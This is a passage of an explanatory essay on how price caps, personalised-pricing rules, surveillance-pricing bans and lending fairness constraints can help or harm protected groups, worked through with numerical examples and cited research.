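Under the fixed-weight cap, consumers could still buy the ten units they bought at the single price for the same total of 30. Since they choose to buy something different at the new prices, they must be better off as a whole, although the high-price group is worse off.

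Under the average-revenue cap, the same reasoning leads to the opposite conclusion. Consumers buy 10.39 units for 31.16, or 3 per unit. The same units would have cost the same amount at a single price of 3, so consumers could have made the same purchases under the one-price rule. They would have preferred different ones, so letting the seller set separate prices makes them worse off.

The seller profits from this freedom by changing its mix of customers. It sells 4.19 units to the low-price group at 1.19 below the cap, which creates 5 of slack. It uses all of that slack to sell 6.19 units to the high-price group at 0.81 above the cap. The low-price group's share of sales has risen from 30% to 40%, so its low price now counts for more in the average.

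The low-price group does best under the average-revenue cap, even though consumers as a whole do worst. If a regulator who uses this cap adds a one-price rule, total consumer surplus rises from 27.96 to 29, but the low-price group's surplus nearly halves, from 8.79 to 4.50. The group would also get 4.50 with no regulation, because it pays a price of 3 in both cases. With the fixed-weight cap, a one-price rule reduces the low-price group's surplus by less, but it also reduces total consumer surplus.

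This harm does not depend on straight-line demand. When either cap binds, the average price equals the cap, so if the seller charges the two groups different prices, one must be above the cap and the other below it. A one-price rule that leads the seller to charge everyone the full cap therefore always raises the price for the group that was paying less and lowers it for the other.

The price gap is again a poor measure of how well each group does. Without a cap, the seller charges one group 5 and the other 3. Under the average-revenue cap, both prices fall by 1.19 but the gap stays at 2, so an audit of the gap would find no improvement. The fixed-weight cap narrows the gap to about 1, but the low-price group pays more than it does under the average-revenue cap.

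Bradley and Price (1988), in *The Economic Regulation of Private Industries by Price Constraints*, had already found that an average-revenue cap produces a wider gap between prices than is best for consumers. In this example, the seller could earn the same profit of 31.16 by charging about 3.55 and 2.13. Total consumer surplus would rise from 27.96 to 28.26, though the low-price group would again lose.

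The effect of an average-revenue cap on total welfare depends on how strict it is. Armstrong and Vickers note that separate prices raise welfare by increasing total output, but reduce it by distributing that output less efficiently between the groups. A small price difference is worth allowing, but when the cap is close to the cost of supply, they find that a ban on price differences is better than complete freedom. With a cap of 2 in the example, moving from a single price to separate prices lowers total welfare from 64 to 63.6 but raises the low-price group's surplus from 8 to 13.3. The stricter cap therefore increases the conflict between that group's interests and total welfare.

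### When a tighter cap raises prices

So far we have assumed that both groups cost the same to serve. But a rural household may cost more to supply than an urban one, and an average-revenue cap can then have perverse effects. Three papers found progressively worse effects, all assuming straight-line demand and two markets with different costs per unit. Bradley and Price showed that tightening the cap can raise one of the prices. Law (1995), in *Tighter Average Revenue Regulation Can Reduce Consumer Welfare*, showed that it can reduce total consumer surplus. Cowan (1997), in *Tight Average Revenue Regulation Can Be Worse Than No Regulation*, showed that it can make total welfare lower than it would be with no cap.

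An example from Cowan's thesis, with his prices multiplied by 100, shows all three effects. Each group buys 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A unit costs $20 to supply to the cheaper group and $40 to the costlier group.

| Cap | Cheaper group pays | Costlier group pays | Costlier group's surplus | All consumers' surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60.00 | $70.00 | $450 | $1,250 | $3,750 |
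| $50 | $41.46 | $63.82 | $655 | $2,368 | $4,486 |
| $44 | $32.94 | $65.49 | $595 | $2,844 | $4,591 |
| $40 | $27.57 | $70.00 | $450 | $3,073 | $4,521 |
| $35 | $23.90 | $82.03 | $161 | $3,057 | $4,109 |
| $30 | $30.00 | $100.00 | $0 | $2,450 | $3,150 |

A loose cap helps both groups. Once the regulator has lowered it from $50 to $44, the costlier group's price starts to rise, as Bradley and Price found. Below $40, that group pays more than it would with no cap. Between $40 and $30, consumers as a whole lose too, which is Law's result. At $30, nobody in the costlier group buys, and total welfare is 16% lower than with no regulation.

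When a firm is at an average-revenue cap of $30, each extra unit it sells allows it another $30 of revenue, whoever buys it. A unit for the group that is cheaper to serve costs $20 and adds $10 to profit, while a unit for the costlier group costs $40 and reduces profit by $10. The firm therefore does best by raising the costlier group's price until its members leave, however much they value the service. Without the cap, it would have kept them, because they would have paid $70 for a unit that cost $40 to provide.

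Loosening the cap from $30 to $35 lowers both groups' prices and raises the firm's profit from $700 to about $1,050, so everybody gains.

A well-meaning regulator could easily choose a cap in the harmful range, such as the average revenue the firm would earn by pricing every unit at cost, because pricing at cost maximises total welfare. Cowan proved that, in this kind of model, setting the cap at that average reduces total welfare below the unregulated level. In the example, the cap would be $28.57. The firm can meet it by dropping the costlier group instead of pricing at cost, and total welfare is then only about $3,160. Cowan's thesis also shows that this cannot happen in the straight-line model if both groups cost the same to serve.

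A fixed-weight cap avoids the problem here. At a uniform price of $30, the two groups would buy equal amounts, so the cap gives their prices equal weight. The firm cannot charge $30 and $100, because the average would be $65 even if nobody paid the higher price. It charges $25 and $35 instead, and total welfare is $4,975, close to the maximum of $5,000.

With fixed weights and a cap of $29, the firm would lose money whatever prices it chose, so it would have to leave both markets or ask for a higher cap. Under an average-revenue cap, it could stay in business by serving only the group that is cheaper to serve. Cowan also found a case where total welfare is slightly higher under the average-revenue cap, because the other group values the service at no more than it costs to supply, so the firm is right to stop supplying it.

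Chen and Liu (2008) dispute a finding from 2000 that a tighter cap can hurt consumers when the price of one product affects demand for another. In *Tighter Price Cap Regulation on Consumer Surplus and Utility*, they argue that the earlier model overlooked a required symmetry between those effects, and that consumers always benefit once it is included. Their conclusion cannot extend to average-revenue caps on firms with unequal costs. In Cowan's example, neither price affects demand for the other product, so the symmetry holds, but consumers still lose.

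### Who controls the weights in a fairness audit

None of these economists wrote about audits of AI systems, but many audit scores are also averages. If an auditor averages a score over the people a deployer chooses to serve, the deployer controls the weights in that average. It can improve the score by changing whom it serves, without treating anyone better.

Suppose a rule says that a face-matching system may wrongly reject at most 1% of genuine users from a protected group. The system wrongly rejects 0.5% of the group's younger members and 2% of its older members. The deployer fails if it checks equal numbers of each, because the average is then 1.25%, but it passes if at least two-thirds of the members it checks are younger. It could reach that share by advertising to younger people, or by sending older people to a branch office before they reach the camera. The older members correspond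 to Cowan's costlier group, since each one the deployer serves uses up some of its error allowance.

An auditor can do the equivalent of fixing the weights by setting a reference population. The auditor might decide from census figures that older and younger members should count equally, and weight their error rates that way whatever the mix of the deployer's customers. The score would fall below 1.25% only if the system made fewer mistakes. The auditor would have to count people the deployer turns away as wrongly rejected, just as a fixed-weight cap counts the $100 price even when nobody pays it. A deployer that turned away every older member would then score 50.25%.

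An auditor might prefer to take the reference population from the deployer's own customers in the previous year, since those records are easy to get. Cowan describes a similar US price cap on the telephone company AT&T, with a fixed ceiling and each year's prices weighted by the previous year's sales. With the demands of 10 − p and 6 − p and a ceiling of 3, if the seller plans only one year ahead, consumer surplus would be 29.31 in the first year. As the weights followed the seller's sales, the surplus would gradually fall to about 28.47, less than under a single price. Using the previous year's sales slows the firm's influence over the weights but does not remove it.

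BT's formula also used the previous year's sales, but it compared what last year's purchases would cost at this year's prices with what they cost at last year's prices. Cowan proves that consumer surplus under this formula never falls from one year to the next, provided demand does not change. The matching audit rule would apply this year's and last year's error rates to the same population and require that the average not rise.

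The analogy between price caps and audits is loose in several respects. Under the average-revenue cap with equal costs, the seller changed its customer mix by offering the low-price group a better deal, and that group's surplus nearly doubled. An AI deployer can change its mix through advertising or eligibility rules without offering anyone a better deal. Its control over the weights is most dangerous when the protected group, or part of it, lowers the score.

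Prices are also easier to observe than errors. A regulator can read a price from a list even if nobody pays it, but a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. For face matching, the auditor can recruit volunteers who match the reference population and test the system on them. For loans, the auditor would have to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the deployer could dispute the estimate.

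Fixed weights also guarantee less in an audit than in a price cap. Under a fixed-weight price cap, consumers as a whole gain because they can still buy what they bought before for the same money. That proof does not apply to error rates, because people do not choose how many errors they receive. With a reference population, the deployer cannot improve its score by changing whom it serves, but it can still reduce errors for younger members and let them rise for older ones.

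## If the deployer can set a price for each person, whom does a fairness rule help?

So far the seller could tell groups apart but charged everyone in a group the same price. A deployer with enough personal data can set a different price for each customer, and a one-price rule may then have the opposite effect.

In the delivery example, the poorer district paid $40 and kept $450 of consumer surplus, and a one-price rule cut that surplus to $200. Now suppose the company's software can calculate exactly what a subscription is worth to each household, and the company charges that amount whenever it covers the $10 cost. All 60 households in the poorer district that value a subscription at more than $10 subscribe, but they keep no surplus. The company's profit across both districts doubles from $3,400 to $6,800. If the council then orders a single price, the company again picks $50, and the poorer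 district's surplus rises from zero to $200.

But only 20 of the district's households still subscribe. The other 40 lose no consumer surplus, because they were paying exactly what the subscription was worth to them. A council that wanted poorer households to have deliveries would still regard this as a failure.

### What more data can do to buyers

When a seller knows something but not everything about individual customers, its data can affect them in almost any way. *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) recounts a 2015 result by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris on how a monopolist and its customers can share the surplus when data split a market into segments. The seller always earns at least as much as it would from its best single price, because it could charge that price in every segment. Buyers' surplus is never negative, because nobody has to buy. Any division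 of the surplus within those limits is possible with some set of segments.

Suppose 50 people value a product at $10, 30 people value it at $4, and it costs nothing to supply. A seller with no data charges everyone $10 and earns $500. A seller with perfect data charges each person the value they place on the product and earns $620. Buyers get no surplus in either case.

Now suppose the data only sort customers into two segments. One contains 31 of the keen buyers, and the other contains the remaining 19 and all 30 casual buyers. In the mixed segment, the seller earns $196 by charging $4 and $190 by charging $10, so it charges $4. All 80 people buy. The 19 keen buyers in the mixed segment save $6 each, so consumers gain $114 in total, and the seller's profit is $506, which is $6 more than without the data. But a seller that controls its own data would rather have data that identify every buyer's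 type.

### Requiring the same spread of prices in each group

Strack and Yang study a seller that knows what each customer would pay and what each costs to serve. The rule requires that, among people who cost the same to serve, both groups face the same distribution of prices:

P(price in M | cost c, group l) = P(price in M | cost c, group h)

for every cost c and every set of prices M. A lender could still charge riskier borrowers more. But if it offers a 9% rate to a tenth of the white applicants with a certain default risk, it must also offer 9% to a tenth of the Black applicants with that risk.

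Members of group l, the low-value group, tend to be willing to pay less than members of group h, the high-value group. As before, either group could be the protected one.

The seller still chooses which members of each group see which prices. Strack and Yang prove that this choice amounts to a matching problem, in which the seller pairs each person in one group with a person in the other and offers both the same price. This guarantees that the two groups see the same prices overall. For each pair, the seller either charges the lower value and sells to both people, or charges the higher value and sells to one. If supply costs nothing and the groups are the same size, a pair with values v_l and v_h earns the seller the larger of 2 × min(v_l, v_h) and max(v_l, v_h).

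The seller therefore wants the values in a pair to be either very close or very far apart. If they are close, it can sell to both people at nearly their full value. If they are far apart, it can charge the higher value and lose only a customer who would have paid little.

For example, suppose the low-value group contains two people who value a service at $20 and $60, and the high-value group contains two who value it at $50 and $100. Without a rule, the seller charges each person their own value and earns $230. Under the rule, it can earn $200 by pairing $60 with $50 and offering both people a price of $50, then pairing $20 with $100 and offering both a price of $100, which only the second accepts. Each group then sees one offer of $50 and one of $100. Pairing $20 with $50 and $60 with $100 would earn only $170.

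The person with the $60 value saves $10. The person with the $20 value doesn't buy, and the other two pay their full value. Strack and Yang find a similar pattern in large markets. Buyers with intermediate values keep some surplus, those with the highest values pay all they are willing to pay, and those with the lowest values don't buy. The seller uses people with low values in one group to balance the high prices it charges in the other.

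The seller usually gives up little under a fairness rule. If the high-value group's gains from trade are 40% larger on average than the low-value group's, the seller keeps at least 77% of the total surplus. In a simulation with no costs, groups of equal size and exponentially distributed values, the seller keeps at least 95%, compared with less than 40% under a single price.

Sometimes the rule achieves nothing. Suppose a service costs $10 to supply, one group's members value it at $5 and $30, and the other's value it at $30 and $80. The seller offers $30 and $80 in both groups, but sends the first group's $80 offer to the person who values the service at $5 and would not have bought it even at cost. An auditor would find identical offers in the two groups, yet the seller still takes the whole surplus. Strack and Yang show that this happens whenever the share of the low-value group who value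 the service below cost is large enough relative to the difference between the groups.

When the rule does leave buyers with some surplus, either group may gain more. The seller tailors its prices more closely to a group that makes up more of the market, so each member of a protected group keeps more surplus when the group is small. How much willingness to pay varies within each group also matters, so a regulator can't predict which group will gain more just from knowing which is poorer.

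These results depend on how much the seller knows. Strack and Yang also consider software that only estimates each person's value, with the true value equally likely to be anywhere from zero to twice the estimate. The seller matches people in much the same way, but buyers now have some surplus to lose. Suppose the estimate is $20 for everyone in the low-value group and $40 for everyone in the high-value group. Without a rule, the seller charges $20 and $40. If it must offer both groups the same price, it charges about $26.67, and the low-value group's average surplus falls from $5 to $2.22. The rule can harm that group because the estimates give the seller little information about individuals beyond their group.

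### Extending the rule to completed sales

In the four-person example, both groups saw the same prices, but two people in the high-value group bought and only one in the low-value group did. A regulator might object and require equal outcomes, so that the same share of each group buys at each price.

The seller can then no longer balance its high prices with offers that the recipients will refuse. Strack and Yang prove that its best response is to rank the people in each group by how much they value the service, pair people of equal rank across the groups, and charge both people in each pair the lower of their two values. The lower value always belongs to the member of the low-value group, who therefore pays everything the service is worth to them. The member of the high-value group keeps the difference between the two values.

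| | No rule | Same offers | Same outcomes | One price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to low-value group | $20, $60 | $100, $50 | $20, $60 | $50, $50 |
| Offers to high-value group | $50, $100 | $50, $100 | $20, $60 | $50, $50 |
| People who buy | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Low-value group's surplus | $0 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| High-value group's surplus | $0 | $0 | $70 | $50 |
| Profit | $230 | $200 | $160 | $150 |

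The stricter rule takes away the low-value group's $10 of consumer surplus and gives the high-value group $70. Strack and Yang warn that if the low-value group is the disadvantaged one, strengthening its protection in this way may hurt it. But the person in that group with a value of $20, who went without under the weaker rule, can buy again.

Requiring equal average surplus would be no help. A seller that charges everyone their full value already leaves both groups with zero.

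### Equal prices or equal access

Access matters most when a product's benefits exceed what its buyers are willing to pay. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) therefore treats equal prices and equal access as separate goals. It considers equal prices suitable for ordinary consumer goods but not for goods such as vaccines, where it would put access first. For loans and insurance, it favours charging the same price to people with the same relevant characteristics. Average prices can still differ between groups, because those characteristics may be more common in one group.

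Kallus and Zhou tested personal prices on data from a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at a randomly chosen price between 100 and 1,000 kronor. They fitted a demand model to the answers and calculated the prices that would bring in the most revenue. With one price for everyone, 24.2% of low-income people would buy the vaccine. With separate prices for low-income and high-income people, 26.7% would, and with personal prices, 27.5%. Requiring equal prices would therefore keep some low-income people from getting vaccinated.

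Personal prices also brought in about 1.7% more revenue than a single price. The revenue figures deserve some caution, because the purchases are predicted from survey answers and Kallus and Zhou's revenue estimate is lower for two separate prices than for one. That shouldn't happen if the prices are optimal, since the seller could set both at the same level.

Their second test used data from a lender that had randomised the interest rates on its small loans. Compared with the best single rate, personal rates increased predicted borrowing among women and people with low incomes. They reduced it among people with higher incomes, whose rates went up.

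### Limiting the spread of personal prices

A regulator could limit the gap between the highest and lowest prices customers pay, instead of comparing groups. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyses this rule for a seller that knows each customer's value, meaning the most they would pay. The seller picks a lowest and a highest price. Customers with values between the two pay their full value, those with higher values pay the highest price, and those with lower values don't buy.

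Suppose 100 people have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and supply costs nothing.

| Permitted gap | Lowest price | Highest price | People who go without | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0 | $100 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $50 | $25 | $75 | 25 | $313 | $4,375 | $4,688 |
| $20 | $40 | $60 | 40 | $800 | $3,400 | $4,200 |
| $0 | $50 | $50 | 50 | $1,250 | $2,500 | $3,750 |

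A tighter limit increases consumer surplus but reduces profit by more, so total welfare falls. Xu and colleagues prove this for several common demand curves, including straight lines. Welfare falls because, under perfect personal pricing, the deployer already served everyone who valued the product at more than its cost. By contrast, narrowing the gap between two group prices in the earlier case raised total welfare as long as both groups stayed in the market.

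All the savings go to people who value the product at more than the highest price, while those who value it least lose access to it. If the protected group is poor, most of its members may be among those who go without. If the group pays a lot because it has few alternatives, it may gain the most.

Xu and colleagues also consider limiting the ratio between the highest and lowest prices, after subtracting the cost of supply from each. For the same consumer surplus, a limit on the difference between prices leaves the seller with at least as much profit as a limit on the ratio. But tightening the ratio limit reliably helps consumers under a wider range of demand curves. In calculations with demand fitted to real data, including 208,085 US car-loan applications, both limits again raised consumer surplus and lowered total welfare.

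The timing of a limit also matters. Elmachtoub and colleagues compared limiting the price gap between groups while the software estimates demand with limiting it later, when the software sets prices. For the same degree of price fairness, the earlier limit left both consumer surplus and total welfare higher. As the earlier limit tightens, the estimated demand model distinguishes less between customers.

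### What happens when firms know only part of the story

Real firms don't know exactly what each customer would pay. CCIA, a technology-industry lobby group, argues that an unsure shop will tend to price low, because it would rather give up a few cents than risk losing the sale. If so, many customers keep some surplus under personal pricing, which they could lose if it were banned.

Dubé and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, tested personal pricing with a large digital firm that sold to other businesses. They randomised prices, trained a demand model on the results, and then tried the model's personal prices in the field. The firm had been charging far less than the most profitable single price, which would raise its profit by 55%. Personal prices would raise expected profit by another 19%. Personal prices reduced total consumer surplus compared with that single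 price, but left more than 60% of customers better off.

The customers were businesses, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about protected groups. It does suggest that most of the extra profit came from using market power that a ban on personal prices would not remove, since the firm could still raise its single price.

A minority of the firm's customers would lose more from personal prices than the majority would gain. A one-price rule would therefore help that minority at the majority's expense. In a consumer market with the same pattern, the rule's effect on a protected group would depend on whether most of the group's members would gain or lose from personal prices.

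Competition can change the result again. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, model several firms selling competing products. Personalised prices help consumers and hurt the firms if most potential customers buy from at least one of the firms, but the opposite happens if many buy from none. Consumers can also be worse off when only some firms have the data to personalise prices than when all or none do.

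### The surveillance-pricing bans of 2026

US lawmakers have moved quickly to ban personal prices. In May 2026, Maryland's governor signed a ban covering grocery stores. Connecticut became the second state with a ban, and New Jersey banned the practice in grocery stores and let shoppers sue. Seattle's ban became law in October. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York City Council passed a ban on 12 November by 44 votes to 5. In mid-November, the city's bill had yet to become law, and a similar bill that the state legislature had passed in June was still waiting for the governor's signature.

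New York City's bill covers prices that an algorithm sets with personal data to charge customers different amounts for the same good or service (EPIC, *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*). It applies online and in stores (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). Firms would face fines of up to $1,000 per violation. The bill exempts "legitimate and transparent" discounts and rewards, including loyalty programmes and discounts for students and veterans.

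Supporters object partly because they think it is unfair to charge people different prices for the same item. Groundwork Collaborative made this objection in *Your Data, Their Profit*, its testimony to a Senate hearing in August. Supporters also make an economic argument. The Sling, an economics website, argues that buyers and firms normally share the surplus from a sale, but firms keep all of it when they can set personal prices. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers lose the advantage of being anonymous when a shop sets its price.

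LPE Project's *Surveillance Pricing Exploiting Information Asymmetries* adds that firms can charge people most when they have the fewest alternatives. The city council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. A stranded passenger may be willing to pay a lot without being rich, so a ban could help vulnerable people in the high-value group. However, public evidence of how widely firms use such methods is limited. In October, the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

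Critics point to the people who now pay less. CCIA argues that personal prices are mostly discounts for price-sensitive customers, who often have lower incomes. Zhang (2026), a pricing scholar, told the Senate hearing that personal prices also affect consumers' access to products and competition between firms.

Most customers gained from personal prices in the experiment by Dubé and Misra. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that when firms use your data to decide what you pay, "you only stand to lose". That would be true if the firm were a monopolist with perfect information, because its customers would keep no surplus. A ban on personal prices is likely to help people whom firms charge more because they are stranded, loyal or unaware of other offers, and to hurt poorer people who get lower prices because they would otherwise not buy.

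The exemptions may reduce that harm. A student who gets an advertised discount can keep it, because the shop can openly identify students as a group. But a poor household that belongs to no such group may lose a discount that it could get only through the firm's software.

Exemptions can also let a firm avoid the ban. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) describes how a firm can raise its price for everybody and then give customers different discounts. In the four-person example, the seller could reproduce its original personal prices by setting a list price of $100 and offering discounts of $80, $50 and $40 to three of the customers. In *How to Actually Ban Surveillance Pricing*, Hepner and Nguyen (2026) argue that Maryland's exemptions for "promotional offers" and "temporary discounts" allow the practice to continue.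 If so, the law would not help the customers who pay most or harm those who pay least.

An exemption for loyalty programmes may also favour large chains, which have more members and so more data. If these chains can keep tailoring their offers while smaller shops cannot, consumers could face the situation Rhodes and Zhou warn about, where only some firms have the data.

Regulators could choose a narrower rule. One option, from Carnegie Mellon University's summary of work by Farboodi and colleagues, is to encourage uses of data that promise large gains and little harm, and to restrict or ban riskier ones. Cities that have already chosen a ban could still use Thereze and Vaidya's before-and-after comparison if they start collecting each group's prices and sales before the ban takes effect.

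## Can equal approval rates hurt the group that gains approvals?

A rule that equalises approval rates can hurt the group that gains approvals if the extra approvals go to people who are likely to fail. A borrower who defaults, for example, may lose a car or a deposit and will find it harder to borrow again. This problem did not arise in the pricing examples, because a lower price never left a buyer worse off.

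Suppose a lender has a fixed model that correctly estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender can choose the score an applicant needs to get a loan. How much to spend on the model's accuracy is a separate decision.

### Why the lender sets two cut-offs

The lender gains 1 when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. It expects to earn p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, from an applicant who repays with probability p, so it wants to lend to anyone whose repayment probability is above 0.8. A borrower gains 1 by repaying and loses 3 by defaulting. The borrower's expected benefit is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, so a loan helps anyone whose repayment probability is above 0.75.

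The protected group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability m, which is below 0.8. The other group also has 100 applicants, of whom 60 repay with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.5. Without a rule, the lender applies a cut-off of 0.8 to everyone. It approves 20% of the protected group and 60% of the other group, and earns 0.5 on each loan, or 40 in total.

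Now a regulator requires equal approval rates. If the lender treats everyone with the same score alike, it can equalise the rates with a single cut-off only by approving everybody or nobody. It therefore sets a separate cut-off for each group.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) proves that this is the best response to a wide range of fairness rules, including rules that only narrow a gap. Consider a rule on approval rates. If the lender approves one person and refuses someone in the same group who is more likely to repay, it can swap the two and raise its profit without changing the group's approval rate. The lender therefore keeps swapping until it has approved the applicants most likely to repay in each group.

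It must then choose the common approval rate. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, show that the lender keeps raising this rate as long as

g_A u_A + g_B u_B > 0,

where g_A and g_B are the two groups' shares of all applicants, and u_A and u_B are the expected profits on the next person in line from each group. Between 20% and 60%, the next person in the protected group brings in 5m − 4, which is a loss, while the next person in the other group brings in 0.5. With groups of equal size, the lender raises the protected group's rate to 60% if m is above 0.7. Otherwise it cuts the other group's rate to 20%.

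The common approval rate always lies between the two unregulated rates. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove this by showing that a move outside that range would lower the profit from both groups. For the same reason, a single price falls between the two separate prices.

### Three outcomes with the same audit score

| | Approvals, protected group | Approvals, others | Protected group's benefit | Others' benefit | Lender's profit |
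|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 60 | 12.0 | 36 | 40 |
| Equal rates, m = 0.78 | 60 | 60 | 16.8 | 36 | 36 |
| Equal rates, m = 0.72 | 60 | 60 | 7.2 | 36 | 24 |
| Equal rates, m = 0.65 | 20 | 20 | 12.0 | 12 | 20 |

When m is 0.78, each of the 40 extra loans costs the lender 0.1 and brings the borrower an expected benefit of 0.12, so the rule works as the regulator hoped.

When m is 0.72, the lender makes the same 40 loans, but each borrower now expects to lose 0.12, so the protected group's benefit falls by 40% even though its approval rate triples. The lender loses 0.4 on each of these loans but still makes them because the alternative is to turn away 40 good borrowers in the other group, each worth 0.5 to the lender.

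When m is 0.65, an extra loan would cost 0.75, so the lender turns away the good borrowers instead. With this levelling down, the other group loses two-thirds of its benefit and the protected group gains nothing.

In this example, the rule helps the protected group if m is between 0.75 and 0.8, harms it if m is between 0.7 and 0.75, and levels down if m is below 0.7. An auditor who compares only approval rates would find them equal in all three cases.

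### Why small groups are more exposed

Liu and colleagues measure how a lending rule changes each group's average credit score. They distinguish relative harm, where a group does worse than it would with an unregulated lender, from active harm, where its average score falls. The case of m = 0.72 is relative harm, since the protected group still gains from the loans overall.

Active harm becomes more likely as the protected group gets smaller. Suppose the group has 50 applicants, of whom 10 repay with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.65. To approve 60% of them, the lender must lend to 20 of the riskier applicants, at a cost of 15. It does so because cutting the other group's rate to 20% would still cost 20. The protected group's benefit falls from 6 to −2, which is worse than if nobody in the group had received a loan. With 100 applicants at the same risk, the lender cut the other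 group's rate instead, and the protected group lost nothing.

If the protected group were twice as large as the other, the lender would make the extra loans only when m was above 0.75, which is when they help the group. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that equal approval rates cause active harm once the protected group is a small enough share of applicants, provided that lending to the group at the other group's unregulated rate would lower its average score.

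They also ran a simulation with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, treating Black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average for anyone with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. When the lender lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan, equal approval rates reduced the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates only among borrowers who would repay, had about the same effect on that group as no rule.

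Neither rule lowered the Black group's average score when the lender lost ten times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan. Such a lender refuses anyone with less than about a 91% chance of repaying, so many of the people it turns away would benefit from a loan. The risk of harm is greatest when the lender's own cut-off is close to the point where loans start to hurt borrowers.

### Do people apply for loans that will hurt them?

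The applicants in the harmful case apply for loans with a negative expected benefit, so they must overestimate their chance of repaying or underestimate what a default will cost them. This is plausible, since a lender with thousands of past loans may know an applicant's risk better than the applicant does. Ben-Porat and colleagues assume in their main model that nobody applies for such a loan. Their guarantee that a rule cannot harm the disadvantaged group, if the regulator identifies that group correctly, depends on this assumption.

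Another objection is that credit scores leave out what the money was for. Someone who eventually defaults on a car loan may have kept a job because of the car. If such benefits are large enough that loans help everyone above 0.7, the harmful range in the example disappears.

The model may also underestimate the protected group. Suppose it estimates m at 0.72 when the true figure is 0.78. The lender makes 40 extra loans expecting to lose 16, but it loses only 4, and the borrowers gain 4.8. Liu and colleagues find that such underestimates make fairness rules harmful in fewer situations. Underestimates also lead the lender to approve fewer people under any rule. If the model estimated m at 0.65, the lender would level down, even though all 80 underrated applicants would have gained from a loan.

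This possibility is the main argument for equalising approval rates. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) treats demographic parity as justified when past data are likely to reflect prejudice and people disagree about what the correct decisions would have been. Its examples include hiring and lending. The harm it identifies to individuals is not being selected, and levelling down does not reduce that harm because it selects nobody new.

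### Other rules for the same lender

Equal opportunity would be better for the protected group in two of the three cases. When m is 0.72, the unregulated lender approves 24% of the protected group's good borrowers and 73% of the other group's. To equalise these shares, it would cut the other group's approvals from 60 to about 20, leaving the protected group's benefit at 12. When m is 0.78, the lender would make about 52 extra loans to the protected group instead of 40, and the group's benefit would rise to about 18.3.

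Liu and colleagues found that in some settings equal opportunity helps the protected group and equal approval rates harm it, while in others the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can also reduce the group's approvals. This happens when the lender would otherwise approve a smaller share of the protected group than of the other group, but a larger share of its good borrowers, as with group B in the earlier example from Ben-Porat and colleagues.

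Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn that a deployer can harm protected groups both by equalising error rates and by ignoring group membership. They think it is often better to treat people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. In the lending example, this means keeping the single cut-off of 0.8. That cut-off avoids the harm at 0.72 and the levelling down at 0.65, but at 0.78 it leaves 80 people without loans that would have helped them. The principle does not determine where the cut-off should be, and the lender sets it to suit its own profit.

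A regulator who knew how loans affect borrowers could set a cut-off of 0.75 for both groups. When m is 0.78, the lender would then approve all 100 protected applicants. Their benefit would rise to 21.6, compared with 16.8 under equal approval rates, and profit would fall from 40 to 32. When m is 0.72 or 0.65, nothing would change. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which the lender gives up a limited amount of profit to help the disadvantaged group as much as possible. Both approaches need a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers, which regulators may not have.

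### How both groups can lose

If the lender can set a separate cut-off for each group, the common approval rate lies between the two original rates, so the two groups cannot both lose approvals. But the law may forbid separate cut-offs. Suppose the lender must equalise approval rates and also give people who are equally likely to repay the same chance of a loan, whatever their group.

The lender can no longer turn away good borrowers in only one group. If it approves everyone who repays with probability 0.9, it approves 40 more people in the other group than in the protected group, so it must also approve 40 of the riskier protected applicants to make up the difference. When m is 0.65, the lender loses 30 on those loans but still has a profit of 10, so it makes them. The protected group's benefit falls to −4. With separate cut-offs, it would have stayed at 12.

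When m is 0.58, the lender would lose 44 on the 40 risky loans, more than it earns from all its good borrowers. It therefore lends to nobody, and both groups lose everything they had gained from its loans.

Hu and Chen also study a classifier that applies the same decision boundary to everyone. Their fairness rule limits how closely group membership can be associated with people's distance from that boundary. Tightening the limit moves the boundary, which can turn rejections into approvals and approvals into rejections in both groups. Over some ranges, tightening it improves the classifier's fairness score without changing any decision.

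Hu and Chen tested this on US census records that researchers often use to predict who earns more than $50,000. As they tightened the limit, the shares of women and men who received the favourable label sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Under some stricter limits, at least one sex did worse than under a looser limit, and neither did better.

A ban on separate cut-offs may be hard to enforce, however. Wilms and Heitz used the same census data to examine an existing method for trading accuracy against equal approval rates. The software was not given anyone's group membership, but its decisions were still close to those that separate cut-offs for each group would produce. This can happen when other facts about a person predict group membership well enough.

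Equalising groups' average benefits instead of their approval rates creates a different danger. In another example from Wilms and Heitz, the deployer profits from approving anyone with more than a one-third chance of success, but approval helps only people whose chance is above one-half. A medical treatment can work like this if it saves patients who have a disease and badly harms those who do not. When the regulator allows only a small gap between the groups' average benefits, the most profitable way to close the gap is to refuse people with high chances in one group and approve those with low chances, whom approval is most likely to hurt.

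### How a lower standard changes the incentive to qualify

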